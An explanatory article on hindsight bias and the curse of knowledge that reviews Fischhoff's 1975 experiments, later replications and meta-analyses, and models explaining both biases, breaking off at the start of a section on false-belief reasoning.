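# Hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge: how they are related

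## What are the two biases, and what did Fischhoff show in 1975?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event to have been more predictable than it was, because one knows how it turned out. For example, a man predicts that a new restaurant will do well, but when it closes within the year, he is sure he saw it coming. The curse of knowledge is the tendency to overestimate what a less-informed person knows or believes, because of one's own knowledge. A local might tell a visitor to turn left where the post office used to be, without realizing that the visitor doesn't know where that was.

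In both biases, someone who knows more estimates the judgment of someone who knows less, and the estimate is too close to what the better-informed person knows now. In hindsight bias the less-informed person is usually one's own past self, and in the curse of knowledge it is somebody else. The distinction is loose, because people also misjudge what others could have foreseen, and psychologists commonly count that as hindsight bias too. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named the curse of knowledge in 1989. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had already reported an experiment on each bias in the 1975 paper that began the study of hindsight bias.

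### The hypothetical design and the memory design

To measure hindsight bias, a researcher needs a judgment made without outcome knowledge (knowledge of how the event turned out). Researchers usually get one in either of two ways.

In the hypothetical design, some participants learn the outcome and answer as if they did not know it, while others answer without ever learning it. The bias is the difference between the two groups' average answers. In the memory design, each participant makes a judgment, learns the outcome, and later tries to recall the judgment. The bias is how much closer the recalled judgment is to the outcome than the original was. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) give an example in *Hindsight Bias*. People who had estimated the height of the Eiffel Tower, and then learned that it is 300 meters, remembered their estimates as closer to 300 than they had been.

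The memory design compares people's answers with their own earlier ones, but anyone who remembers the original answer perfectly will show no bias, so the result depends partly on how much people have forgotten. The hypothetical design avoids this problem because there is no earlier answer to remember, but it compares different people, and small groups will differ somewhat by chance.

### Three experiments on outcome knowledge

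In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff tested his predictions that telling people an outcome would make it seem more likely to them and that they would be largely unaware of the change. He called the first effect creeping determinism, the tendency to see reported outcomes as having been relatively inevitable.

In Experiment 1, students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Another described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two more came from a psychotherapist's case reports. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. A "Before" group read only the passage. Four "After" groups also read a sentence that presented one of the outcomes, different for each group, as what had really happened. Only one outcome was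 true, so three of the four After groups read something false. Everyone then divided 100 percent among the four outcomes according to how likely they thought each had been.

Fischhoff ran two of the four events twice, with different classes, which made six runs of four outcomes each and so 24 comparisons. In all 24, people who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than the Before group did. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, with a range from 3.6 to 23.4, and 22 of the 24 differences were statistically significant on their own. True and false reports both had the effect. These are the figures for the Gurkha war among the English-speaking students, with about 20 people in each group:

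| Outcome | Probability from the Before group | Probability from those who read that it happened | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 |

The last column is the ratio of the odds implied by the other two. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. For a British victory, the Before group's odds were 33.8 to 66.2, or about 0.51. Among those who read that the British had won, the odds were 57.2 to 42.8, or about 1.34, which is roughly 2.6 times as high. The shift of 23.4 percentage points was the largest in the experiment. Across all 24 comparisons, the multiplier averaged just under 2 and tended to be larger for outcomes that the Before group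 had thought unlikely.

Only 2.1 percent of After participants gave the reported outcome a probability of 100 percent, and most seem to have felt that things could still have gone another way. The effect is a moderate shift in a consistent direction, as the word "creeping" conveys.

Outcome knowledge also changed which facts seemed to matter. Participants rated each of the twelve statements in the passage on a seven-point scale for its importance in determining the outcome. One statement in the war passage was that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Hebrew-speaking students who had no outcome report gave it an average of 4.28, while those who read of a British victory gave it 5.78 and those who read of a Gurkha victory 4.11. The remark that the British campaign "was not glorious" scored highest among those who read of a Gurkha victory, at 5.89, compared with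 4.61 after a British victory and 4.50 without an outcome.

In Experiment 2, the original hypothetical design, Fischhoff asked people to set the outcome aside, which he had not done in Experiment 1. Eighty statistics students read all four passages, each with an outcome attached, and were told to answer as they would have "had you not known what happened". If they could do this, their answers should have matched those of the Before groups in Experiment 1. Instead, they gave the reported outcome a higher probability than the Before groups had in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average. This was not statistically significantly different from the earlier 10.8. The relevance ratings followed the same pattern. Students told to ignore a British victory believed that they would have seen the importance of the officers' hard-won caution even without knowing the outcome.

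The war passage, which had produced the largest shift in Experiment 1, produced almost none here. Students who were trying to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8 percent, compared with 29.4 percent in the Before group. Fischhoff saw no reason for this beyond sampling error, which is plausible with groups of 15 to 20. Most of the 9.2-point average shift therefore came from the other three events.

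Experiment 3 asked about other people instead of the past self, so it has the form of the curse of knowledge. Ninety-four students guessed how students at other universities, who did not know what had happened, had judged the same events. In 14 of 16 comparisons, guessers who had an outcome report attributed higher probabilities to the uninformed students than guessers without one did, by 8.7 points on average. The guess for a British victory was 39.4 percent with a report and 26.4 percent without one. Guessers without a report came within 3.5 points, on average, of the answers that Before participants had given in Experiment 1. They therefore judged their peers reasonably well, and the outcome report caused the others' errors.

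Compared with the 10.8-point average in Experiment 1, these averages suggest that the instructions helped little. About 85 percent of the effect remained when people tried to answer as their uninformed selves, and about 81 percent when they tried to answer as somebody else. This comparison is rough because the students were different each time, and the 10.8 points are an average of six runs, while the later experiments used four events. Fischhoff printed full figures for four of the six runs, one for each event, and those four average 13.5 points. Using 13.5 lowers the shares to about 68 and 64 percent, so either way well over half of the effect remained despite the instructions.

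Experiment 3 is relevant whenever one person judges another's foresight. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an Italian court that in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for manslaughter because they had failed to warn the public of an earthquake that killed about 300 people. Bernstein and colleagues think the judges, who knew about the earthquake, probably overestimated what the group could have known six days before it. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists. A single verdict cannot show hindsight bias as an experiment can, because no second court heard the same evidence without knowing about the earthquake.

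### Remembered forecasts of Nixon's trips

Participants in the 1975 experiments made no forecasts of their own. Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth collected real forecasts in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974, published in a journal the following year), which became the first well-known use of the memory design. They asked Israeli students to forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. For each trip, the students gave probabilities for fifteen possible events, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the two superpowers agreeing to a joint space program. Fischhoff and Beyth did not tell the students that there would be a follow-up. Between about two weeks and several months after the trip, they asked the same students to reproduce their original probabilities, and then to mark which events they believed had happened.

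About two-thirds of the students misremembered mostly in the expected direction, toward what they now believed had happened. The bias was clearer for events they thought had occurred. About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving these events a higher probability than they had. For events they thought had not occurred, only 57 percent showed the matching downward shift, which is not reliably different from chance. The upward shift seems to have become more common with time, appearing in 67 percent of students after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

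Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines relating students' original probabilities to the ones they remembered giving. For events a student believed had happened, the typical remembered probability, in percent, was 54 plus 0.37 times the original, so a forecast of 30 percent was remembered as about 65 percent. For events believed not to have happened, it was 7 plus 0.63 times the original, so a forecast of 30 percent was remembered as about 26 percent. The lines were fitted to medians, some of which, at the extremes, came from very few answers, so they describe a tendency and would not reliably predict what any one student remembered.

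The study had two weaknesses. Only 53 percent of the students who made forecasts were in class for the second questionnaire, and Fischhoff and Beyth reached others by mail. The instructions also told students who could not remember a number to give the one they would have given at the time, so the results combine memory with reconstruction. This mixing may matter less than it seems, because other students, who had never made a forecast and only tried to work out what they would have predicted, showed much the same bias.

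One consequence was that the remembered forecasts contained few surprises, so a student looking back over them would have found little sign of having misjudged anything. In the original forecasts, 10 percent of the events that students had called impossible happened, as far as the students knew. In the remembered forecasts, hardly any event with a probability below 30 percent had happened.

### When is a changed probability an error?

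People can be right to raise their estimate of an event's probability after it happens. Fischhoff raises this as an objection to his own Experiment 1, and he and Beyth illustrate it with an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Someone draws four balls, putting each back before drawing the next, and gets two reds and two blues. The chance that the fifth ball will be blue is then 50 percent. If it is blue, that is evidence that the urn holds more blue balls than one had reason to think, so the best estimate of the chance of drawing blue all along is now more than 50 percent. If every proportion was equally likely at the start, the correct estimate rises from 1/2 to 4/7, or about 57 percent.

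The students in Experiment 1 may have been doing something similar. A British victory is some evidence of how strong the British were in 1814, so a reader who believes the report can reasonably conclude that victory was more likely than the passage alone suggested. Nobody can say how large that increase should be, because the war happened only once and there is no urn from which to calculate the odds. Fischhoff suspected that much of the apparent wisdom of hindsight was sophistry, but Experiment 1 could not prove it.

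The later experiments do not depend on that question, because they concerned what people thought, or would have thought, before learning the outcome. After the fifth draw, the chance of blue from this urn is 57 percent, but the correct answer to "What would you have said before the fifth draw?" is still 50 percent. Someone who replies 57 is wrong about their earlier view, even if their present one is sensible. In Experiment 2, participants estimated the judgment they would have made without knowing the outcome. In Experiment 3, they estimated the judgment others had made, and in the Nixon study, students tried to recall numbers they had written down themselves. In each case the answers could be checked against a standard other than the participant's present opinion, and they erred in the direction of the outcome.

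Learning and bias can also occur together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* starts from a study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), in which people estimated values for a set of objects and then learned some true values from the same domain. Their memories of their earlier estimates shifted toward the truth, even for objects whose true values they had not seen. Their estimates for new objects also improved, which shows that they had learned from the values they were given.

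Fischhoff and Beyth use an example to explain why misremembering a forecast matters in practice. A forecaster gives an event a 30 percent chance, it happens, and she is unprepared. Later she remembers having said 50 percent. She decides to be ready next time for anything with a 50 percent chance, so she is unprepared again when another event she gave a 30 percent chance happens. If she had remembered her real forecast, she might have concluded that her information was poor and that she should expect a fair number of surprises.

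### Replications and average effects

Fischhoff worked with groups of about 20 students, so it matters whether larger studies get the same results. The FORRT replication atlas, a public index of repeated studies, has three entries for the 1975 paper, one for a successful replication and two for failed ones.

*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) reports the successful replication, which repeated Experiment 2 very closely with 890 people. The average effect was d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Chen and colleagues also used 608 people to repeat an experiment from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977), in which participants made judgments about the future, and found a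 smaller effect of 0.40.

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Experiment 2 with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who had an outcome report and people who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was d = 0.12, a fifth of the size Chen and colleagues had found. They concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well. Their project had called for adapting the passages to Brazilian readers, whereas Chen and colleagues had stayed very close to the original. Adapting the wording could weaken the effect, but neither result shows that it did.

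A small sample is a less likely explanation. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants among the five groups that the design implies, each group had about 86 people. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.60 nearly every time, but far too few to detect one of 0.12 reliably. The 95 percent confidence interval for their pooled estimate of 0.12 runs from 0.07 to 0.37, which excludes zero and would normally count as evidence for a small effect. However, the estimate is oddly far from the middle of the interval, so one of the limits may be a misprint. If the upper limit is right, the Brazilian result conflicts with a value of 0.60 but is compatible with a modest hindsight bias.

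The atlas's third entry is Pinto (2024), another failed replication with an added measure of depressive symptoms. It is probably not independent of the study by Seda and colleagues, who also studied depressive symptoms and whose main result is summarized in nearly the same words. *Inaction Inertia Effect* (Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) lists Fatori, Batistuzzo and a Leonardo Restani Seda Pinto as co-authors, so "Seda" and "Pinto" seem to be one researcher under two surnames, perhaps with one set of data. It is therefore fairer to count one clear success and one failure, and the success had about twice as many participants.

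The evidence for hindsight bias extends beyond Experiment 2. Blank and colleagues counted more than 150 articles and chapters on it by 2007, and two teams have pooled the results of many studies. In *The Hindsight Bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found an average correlation of 0.17 between outcome knowledge and judgment, which corresponds to a d of about 0.35. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) found an average d of 0.39. Both figures lie between the two replications' results of 0.60 and 0.12. Because they combine different designs and materials, they don't predict what a particular experiment will find, but an effect somewhat below medium is a better default expectation than either replication's result.

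In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff describes the bias as a failure to realize how much an observed event has changed one's view of the world. He considers this a kind of overconfidence, because people underestimate how much they had to learn. Researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings, and specialists in fields such as medical diagnosis, patent law and safety engineering treat it as a practical problem. Fischhoff writes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might help.

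## Why does knowing an outcome change how predictable it seems?

Fischhoff's 1975 paper gave several possible explanations. He preferred the idea of assimilation, that people immediately absorb an outcome into everything else they know about the event to make a coherent whole. Someone who reads that the British beat the Gurkhas starts to see the officers' hard-won caution as important. Victory then seems to fit the earlier situation, and other endings become harder to imagine. Fischhoff and Beyth added that people tend to forget, play down or reinterpret facts that do not fit.

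Fischhoff also considered anchoring, in which people start from a number that stands out and adjust it too little. A reader who knows that the British won might start from 100 percent, look for reasons to go lower, and stop too soon. Another possibility he considered was that people reason backward from the outcome to its causes. This could hide the points where events might have gone another way, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turns. He favored assimilation because it best explained why people underestimated how much the outcome affected their own views. He argued that making sense of the past is so natural and effortless that people may not notice any change.

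Later experiments cast some doubt on the claim that hindsight bias is effortless. Bernstein and colleagues describe one in which people had to keep a number in mind during the task. Those with a two-digit number showed hindsight bias, but those with an eight-digit number did not, which suggests that the bias takes some mental work. People held the number in mind both while learning the correct answers and while trying to recall their own, so the distraction could have disrupted either step. Discrediting the correct answer also weakens the bias. Bernstein and colleagues cite two studies as showing that it eliminates the bias, but Kreis (2025), in *On the Factors Shaping Numerical Real-World Estimation*, cites one of them as showing only a partial reduction.

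### Three levels of hindsight bias

*Hindsight Bias*, a 2012 review by the psychologists Neal Roese and Kathleen Vohs, gathers these and later explanations into one model. Their example is a voter who thinks, when Barack Obama accepts the Democratic nomination in August 2008, that he has about a 60 percent chance of becoming president. After he wins in November, she looks back and concludes that his chances in August were at least 80 percent. In the model, her hindsight bias can occur at three levels, each with its own main causes:

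| Level | What the voter thinks | How researchers measure it | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory distortion | "I said it would happen" | They compare her recalled estimate with the one she gave | Recollection, knowledge updating |
| Inevitability | "It had to happen" | They ask whether any other outcome was possible | Sensemaking |
| Foreseeability | "I knew it would happen" | They ask how easy the outcome was to predict | Fluency, need for order, self-esteem |

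The higher levels influence the lower ones. If the voter is sure she knew Obama would win, she will probably also think his victory was inevitable. But she could think it was inevitable without believing she had known it beforehand.

Recollection is the attempt to retrieve the original estimate. If the voter cannot remember saying 60 percent, she has to work out what she probably said, and she does so knowing who won. Learning the outcome may also make the old number harder to retrieve. Roese and Vohs think failures of recollection matter less than knowledge updating, which is the merging of new information with what a person already knows. News of the victory strengthens the voter's memories of things that fit it, such as large crowds at Obama's rallies, but does not bring back her old doubts. She then uses these changed memories to reconstruct her estimate.

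Knowing an outcome can even change what people remember of the events before it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Carli, participants read about a romantic encounter, which for some of them ended in rape. A week later, those participants misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending, while the others remembered something closer to a typical date.

Sensemaking takes more thought than knowledge updating. The voter builds a causal story, perhaps that the financial crisis doomed the governing party, and the better the story, the more inevitable the result seems. Roese and Vohs take part of their explanation from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. People can see that many causes might lead to many outcomes when they look ahead, but in hindsight they focus on the one outcome that occurred and ask what produced it. They therefore neglect chance and overestimate how well anyone could have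 predicted the event.

If sensemaking matters, knowing an outcome should have little effect when nothing else a person knows helps to explain it. Yopchick and Kim tested this in 2012 with a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi, as Bernstein and colleagues describe. Participants who learned that the Hutu had won, and that their troops were better disciplined, overestimated how likely a Hutu victory would seem to an uninformed person. There was no bias when the extra fact was irrelevant, such as that the Hutu had started by marching west. When the Tutsi won despite the Hutu's better discipline, the bias reversed, and participants thought an uninformed person would expect the Hutu to win. These results are hard to explain with the simple version of anchoring, in which people start at 100 percent for whatever happened and adjust too little.

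Most experiments compare one estimate before an event with one after it, although the voter's confidence probably changed many times between August and November. Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009), whose work the 2012 review summarizes, had people repeatedly estimate the likelihood of an outcome while they followed events in a video or a text. After learning the outcome, participants tried to recreate their earlier estimates. They reproduced the shape of the curve well, including how steeply their confidence had risen, but placed the entire curve too early.

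Misremembering when her confidence changed can lead the voter to make the usual error about how confident she was. Suppose her confidence rose steadily from 60 percent at the end of August to 80 percent at the end of October, or 10 points a month. If she remembers each gain as having come a month early, she will remember being 70 percent confident at the end of August. The error would be larger if her confidence had risen faster, and there would be no error during a long period in which it had stayed the same.

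### Ease, order and self-esteem

Fluency is the ease with which people process information or reach a judgment. In fluency misattribution, people mistake the ease with which something comes to mind for a sign that it was likely or is widely known. For example, a voter who finds it easy to explain why Obama won may take that ease as a sign that she could have predicted his win.

To separate the feeling of ease from the reasons themselves, researchers asked people for either two reasons or ten. Most people can easily think of two but struggle to reach ten. When the reasons were for the actual outcome, people who gave two showed more hindsight bias than those who gave ten, even though ten reasons should make the outcome seem more predictable if only their content mattered. When the reasons were for an outcome that had not happened, people who gave two showed less bias than those who gave ten.

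*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2002 study of this kind that used the war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who had to list two thoughts about an alternative outcome came to see it as more likely, while those who had to list ten came to see it as less likely. In related work, the effect vanished when experimenters encouraged people to attribute the ease or difficulty they felt to something arbitrary, such as the lighting in the room, which is good evidence that the feeling itself matters. However, the psychologists Sanna and Schwarz co-wrote all the studies that Roese and Vohs cite for the two-or-ten pattern, so the finding would be more secure if other teams had repeated it.

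Computer animation may also create a misleading sense of ease. In a 2006 experiment by Roese and four colleagues, hindsight bias was more than twice as large when people watched an animation of a traffic accident as when they saw it described in text and a diagram. This result supports the general idea better than it supports the model, because the experiment measured inevitability, while fluency is supposed to affect mainly foreseeability. Animation can also make one driver more prominent than another, and so suggest a simple causal story.

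The remaining causes are motives. People like to see the world as orderly, and those with a stronger need for control or for definite answers show more hindsight bias. People also want to think well of themselves, but the evidence on how this affects hindsight bias is mixed. Several studies found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, perhaps because a person who could not have seen a failure coming deserves less blame for it. Other studies found more hindsight bias after bad outcomes. For example, when Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election for prime minister, his supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did.

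Roese and Vohs offer two ways to reconcile these results. One is that a bad outcome affects the levels differently. People look for an explanation, which makes the outcome seem inevitable, but they protect their self-esteem by denying that they could have foreseen it. The other is that claims of foresight depend on whether the person had control over the outcome. The manager of a losing campaign has reason to say that nobody could have predicted the defeat, while a voter who only watched can flatter herself that she knew. Both are plausible, but they address conflicting results that were already known, so fitting those results is weak support. The suggestion about control is easier to test, because researchers can put some people in charge of a decision, make others bystanders, and predict which group will claim more foresight.

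The division into levels also needs more evidence. Roese and Vohs call the empirical basis "sparse" and rely chiefly on experiments by Nestler, Blank and Egloff (2010), which suggested that the levels can change separately. A strong test would change one cause, such as the quality of the explanation, and check whether this changed how inevitable the outcome seemed without affecting memory.

The model also covers only hindsight bias. The review's main text never mentions the curse of knowledge, and at least one of the model's causes does not apply to it, because forgetting one's own estimate cannot explain a mistake about what someone else thinks.

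### A retest of knowledge updating

Knowledge updating has had more direct tests since the review. In 2000, Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer proposed that people who cannot remember an estimate make it again, using what they know now. Suppose a man guesses that a jam doughnut contains 15 grams of sugar, learns that it contains 29, and later remembers guessing 25. Anchoring can explain this, because he may have started at 29 and adjusted too little. Knowledge updating can explain it too, because he now knows more about sugar. If he instead learns only about other foods, he has no correct answer for the doughnut to use as an anchor, but he still knows more about how much sugar foods contain, so knowledge updating could explain a change in his remembered guess and anchoring could not.

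*Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation* (Groß, Kreis and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the populations of countries, and the results favored knowledge updating. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* tested it again with the sugar content of food, which is more familiar to most people and involves much smaller numbers. The analysis covered 300 people, who estimated the sugar in 32 foods, such as an 85-gram kiwi. They then spent about four minutes on one of four kinds of material, tried to recall their estimates, and estimated the sugar in 32 new foods.

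The table shows how the average error, or distance from the true value, changed from the original estimates. A drop for the recalled estimates indicates hindsight bias, and a drop for new foods indicates learning.

| What people saw | Change in error, recalled estimates | Change in error, new foods |
|---|---|---|
| True values for the same foods | −2.9 g | −6.6 g |
| True values for other foods | −2.3 g | −3.7 g |
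| The same numbers as the first group, labeled as longitudes of European cities | +0.9 g | +0.5 g |
| An unrelated text | +1.1 g | −0.9 g |

None of the changes in the bottom two rows is clearly different from zero. People who had seen values only for other foods showed hindsight bias, and their bias was not reliably smaller than that of people who had seen the answers. The city longitudes had no such effect, so people had to see numbers they could use to learn about sugar. This does not rule out anchoring in general, because participants saw all the numbers before they recalled anything. Kreis and her co-authors note that anchoring might play a larger part if each number appeared just before the matching question.

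Knowledge updating does not explain everything either. If people had simply estimated again using their updated knowledge, their recalled estimates should have improved as much as their estimates for new foods, but they improved much less. Some memory of the original answers probably limited the improvement. The analysis excluded answers that people recalled exactly, 33 to 40 percent of the total. Exact recall was somewhat rarer in the two groups that had learned about sugar, which is consistent with new knowledge interfering with recall.

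The bias was larger where people had known less. Among those who saw the correct answers, initial estimates for drinks were off by an average of 20.3 grams, and recalled estimates were 5.1 grams closer to the truth. For oils and fats, the initial error was 7.1 grams and the shift was 1.9 grams. In both cases the shift was about a quarter of the initial error, so people may have shown more bias about drinks mainly because their initial estimates were further from the truth.

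The two studies of knowledge updating share three authors, and both concern quantities for which many similar examples exist. Knowing the sugar content of a plum, for example, helps a person estimate that of a kiwi. It is less clear how much a person learns from a single election result, so the findings may not fully apply to the voter.

### What reduces the bias?

Warnings about hindsight bias do little, but explaining how other outcomes could have happened seems to reduce it. In a 1988 study by Arkes, Faust, Guilmette and Hart, clinicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned which of several diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal or Alzheimer's disease, had proved correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been correct. These clinicians showed less hindsight bias than the others, but they still showed some. Slovic and Fischhoff found much the same in 1977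 when they asked people to explain how an experiment could have had the opposite result.

Munnich and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 112 online workers and one with 166 psychology students, to test whether learning the results of research makes them seem less surprising and more likely to replicate. They found little hindsight bias in either experiment. Every participant had first explained how the research could have turned out differently, and the researchers suspect that this exercise inadvertently removed the bias. They had no comparison group that skipped the exercise, so their materials may have produced little bias to begin with.

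The remedy can backfire if people try to think of too many alternatives. Someone who struggles to think of a tenth way Obama might have lost may take the difficulty as a sign that he could hardly have lost. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend considering two or three alternatives at most. An alternative can also strengthen the bias if it supplies a satisfying cause for what did happen. For example, thinking that Obama would have lost without the financial crisis can make the crisis seem a neat explanation of his victory.

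Roese and Vohs suggest judging past decisions soon after the event, perhaps within a few hours, because some studies found that hindsight bias grows with time. But Bernstein and colleagues cite a result in which people showed less bias a week after learning the correct answers than they did immediately. The findings may differ because many people will have forgotten the answer to a trivia question after a week, while few voters forget who became president.

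It is unclear whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. A 1991 analysis of earlier studies linked expertise to smaller bias, but a larger analysis in 2004, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relationship. In one of the more careful individual studies, baseball players swung real bats at simulated pitches, predicted where each ball would land, saw the result, and then tried to recall their prediction. Experts showed less bias than novices.

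Experts may remember their predictions better, and if their predictions are also more accurate, there is less room for bias. But they also find explanations more easily, which could strengthen their feeling that they knew all along. Roese and Vohs suggest that expertise might therefore reduce memory distortion while making outcomes seem more foreseeable. They expect expertise to help most in fields such as weather forecasting, where people get frequent and clear feedback, and less among judges or political experts. They base this largely on research on overconfidence, and direct tests of hindsight bias would be more convincing.

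## Do the two biases have one cause?

Psychologists disagree about how closely hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge are related, partly because they use the names differently. Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, use both names for a difficulty in ignoring what one knows when taking a less-informed perspective, whether somebody else's or one's own in the past. This shared definition doesn't establish a shared cause, because people might misjudge their past selves for one reason and other people for another.

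Hindsight bias may be one case of a general difficulty in setting knowledge aside. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson argued in 1999 that people estimate what others know by starting from what they know themselves, and often adjust too little. Royzman, Cassidy and Baron called the general difficulty "epistemic egocentrism" in 2003. Birch and Bernstein (2007), in *What can children tell us about hindsight bias*, proposed that adults' hindsight bias and some of young children's mistakes about other minds reflect the same basic limitation, which is that current knowledge biases any attempt to recall or imagine knowing less.

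The difficulty seems to be specific to knowledge. Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein describe a 2003 experiment in which children aged 3 to 5 judged whether a puppet named Percy knew what was inside some toys. Children who had seen inside the toys overestimated Percy's knowledge, but children who had not seen inside did not overestimate his ignorance. If the children had assumed that Percy's mind was like their own, both groups should have misjudged what he knew.

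The two biases do not share every cause, since forgetting one's own estimate matters only for hindsight bias. They could still share their most important cause, or they could merely look alike.

### The weighted-average model

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, described the bias with a simple formula:

Estimate of the less-informed judgment = w × better-informed judgment + (1 − w) × less-informed judgment

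Suppose people who have read a report on a company predict, on average, that it will earn $3.00 a share, and it then earns $4.00. Someone who knows the real figure guesses that the average prediction was $3.30. That guess is 30 percent of the way from the prediction to the truth, so w is 0.3. A person with a w of 1 assumes that everybody else knows the real figure too. The correct, unbiased value is 0, because someone who has all of another person's information and more should ignore the extra information when estimating what the other would conclude.

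Camerer and colleagues regarded hindsight bias as the counterpart of this error in judgments about one's past self. The shares of the effect that remained in Fischhoff's Experiments 2 and 3 are rough estimates of w. They were similar for the past self and for other people, which is consistent with a shared cause. But w measures only the size of an error, and different processes could produce errors of the same size.

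The economists also tested whether money and competition would remove the bias. They asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from reports written that January. Two months later, two groups of nine other students read the same reports with the actual earnings added. These students traded assets that paid out the 51 students' average prediction, so they had to ignore the actual earnings to price the assets correctly. Prices settled between the average prediction and the actual earnings.

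Another 32 students, who also knew the actual earnings, guessed the average predictions without trading. They earned a dollar for each guess within 10 percent of the right answer, and 13 of them learned the right answer after each guess. Their guesses were still clearly biased, and the students who got feedback did no better than the others. Students who did not know the actual earnings made no consistent error in guessing the predictions.

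The traders' bias was about half that of the students who guessed alone, but the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The comparison is also loose, because the traders came from a different university and had taken part in market experiments before. Less biased traders made slightly more than their share of the bids, offers and deals, which may have pulled the others toward the right price.

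Paying people to be accurate does not remove hindsight bias either. This similarity is only weak evidence of a common cause, because many unrelated biases could be just as hard to remove.

### Inhibition and fluency

*A 'curse of knowledge' in the absence of knowledge?* (Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues, 2017) discusses two mechanisms that might produce the curse of knowledge. One is a failure of inhibition, in which people cannot fully suppress what they know. The other is fluency misattribution, which Roese and Vohs count among the causes of hindsight bias.

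For example, a doctor might overestimate how many patients know the word "hypertension". If the problem is inhibition, she can't stop thinking of the word's meaning when she tries to imagine not knowing it. If the problem is fluency misattribution, the word feels easy to her, so she thinks it is an easy word. Either mechanism could also make her overestimate how likely she was to know the word before medical school.

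If one mechanism causes both biases, anything that strengthens or weakens it should change both, and people prone to one should tend to be prone to the other. Researchers can also distinguish failed inhibition from fluency misattribution, because inhibition can fail only if a person has knowledge to suppress, while misattribution requires only a feeling of ease.

Birch and colleagues used this difference in three experiments with 359 students, who judged how common certain knowledge was among their peers. Familiarity made the students think that more of their peers would know an answer, even when the students did not know it themselves. Students who did not know the answer could not have failed to suppress it, so fluency misattribution is enough to produce a curse of knowledge. It need not be the usual cause, since people who do know the answer may also have trouble suppressing it. The experiments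 that asked people for two or ten reasons suggest that a feeling of ease affects hindsight bias too. Fluency is therefore a good candidate for a shared mechanism, although the two sets of experiments used different people and different tasks.

Tullis and Feder question whether the curse of knowledge comes from relying too much on one's own knowledge. In *The curse of knowledge when predicting others' knowledge* (2023), people studied facts and estimated how well novices would know them. As people studied, their own experience became a worse guide to what novices knew, and they relied on it less. When the researchers reduced this reliance further, the estimates did not become more accurate. Tullis and Feder concluded that learning deprives people of useful cues. Someone who struggles with a question has a hint that others will struggle too, but after studying the answers, they may find the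 questions that are hard for novices as easy as the rest.

This finding is hard to explain by inhibition alone, because relying less on one's own knowledge should then have helped. It fits better with a role for fluency, since learning changes which questions feel easy. A person looking back on a forecast may also have lost the feeling of uncertainty that would help them reconstruct it, but the study tested only judgments about other people.

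### Muffled words

Higham, Neil and Bernstein (2017), in *Auditory Hindsight Bias*, tested whether fluency works the same way in the hypothetical and memory designs. Participants heard a clear word followed by a muffled one. The two words were either related, such as "reflect" and "mirror", or unrelated, such as "humid" and "guard". On half the trials, participants heard the second word clearly before they heard it muffled.

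In the hypothetical design, participants judged how easily peers who did not know the muffled word would recognize it. The researchers expected fluency to affect these judgments. After "reflect", a muffled "mirror" is already fairly easy to hear, so knowing the word helps little. Knowing the word helps more when the preceding word is unrelated. If people mistake this added ease for clarity, they should show more bias after unrelated words, and they did.

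In the memory design, participants tried to recall their earlier ratings of the muffled words. Knowing the word raised the recalled ratings, but the increase did not depend on whether the clear word was related. Higham and colleagues concluded that people used their new knowledge to reconstruct their earlier ratings and paid little attention to how easy the word was to hear now.

This is some of the best evidence that the two biases can have different causes, because one group judged other people and the other judged their past selves. But the first group also had to imagine a judgment, while the second tried to remember one. A third group could have estimated what they themselves would have heard without knowing the word. If fluency had affected those estimates as it affected judgments about peers, the important difference would be between imagining and remembering rather than between oneself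 and others.

### Knowledge and false beliefs

If people have a general difficulty setting knowledge aside, it should also affect false-belief reasoning, which is working out what someone will do or think when they believe something untrue. In a standard test for children, Sally puts a ball in a box and leaves, and Anne moves the ball under a basket. Most 3-year-olds say Sally will look under the basket, while most 5-year-olds correctly choose the box.

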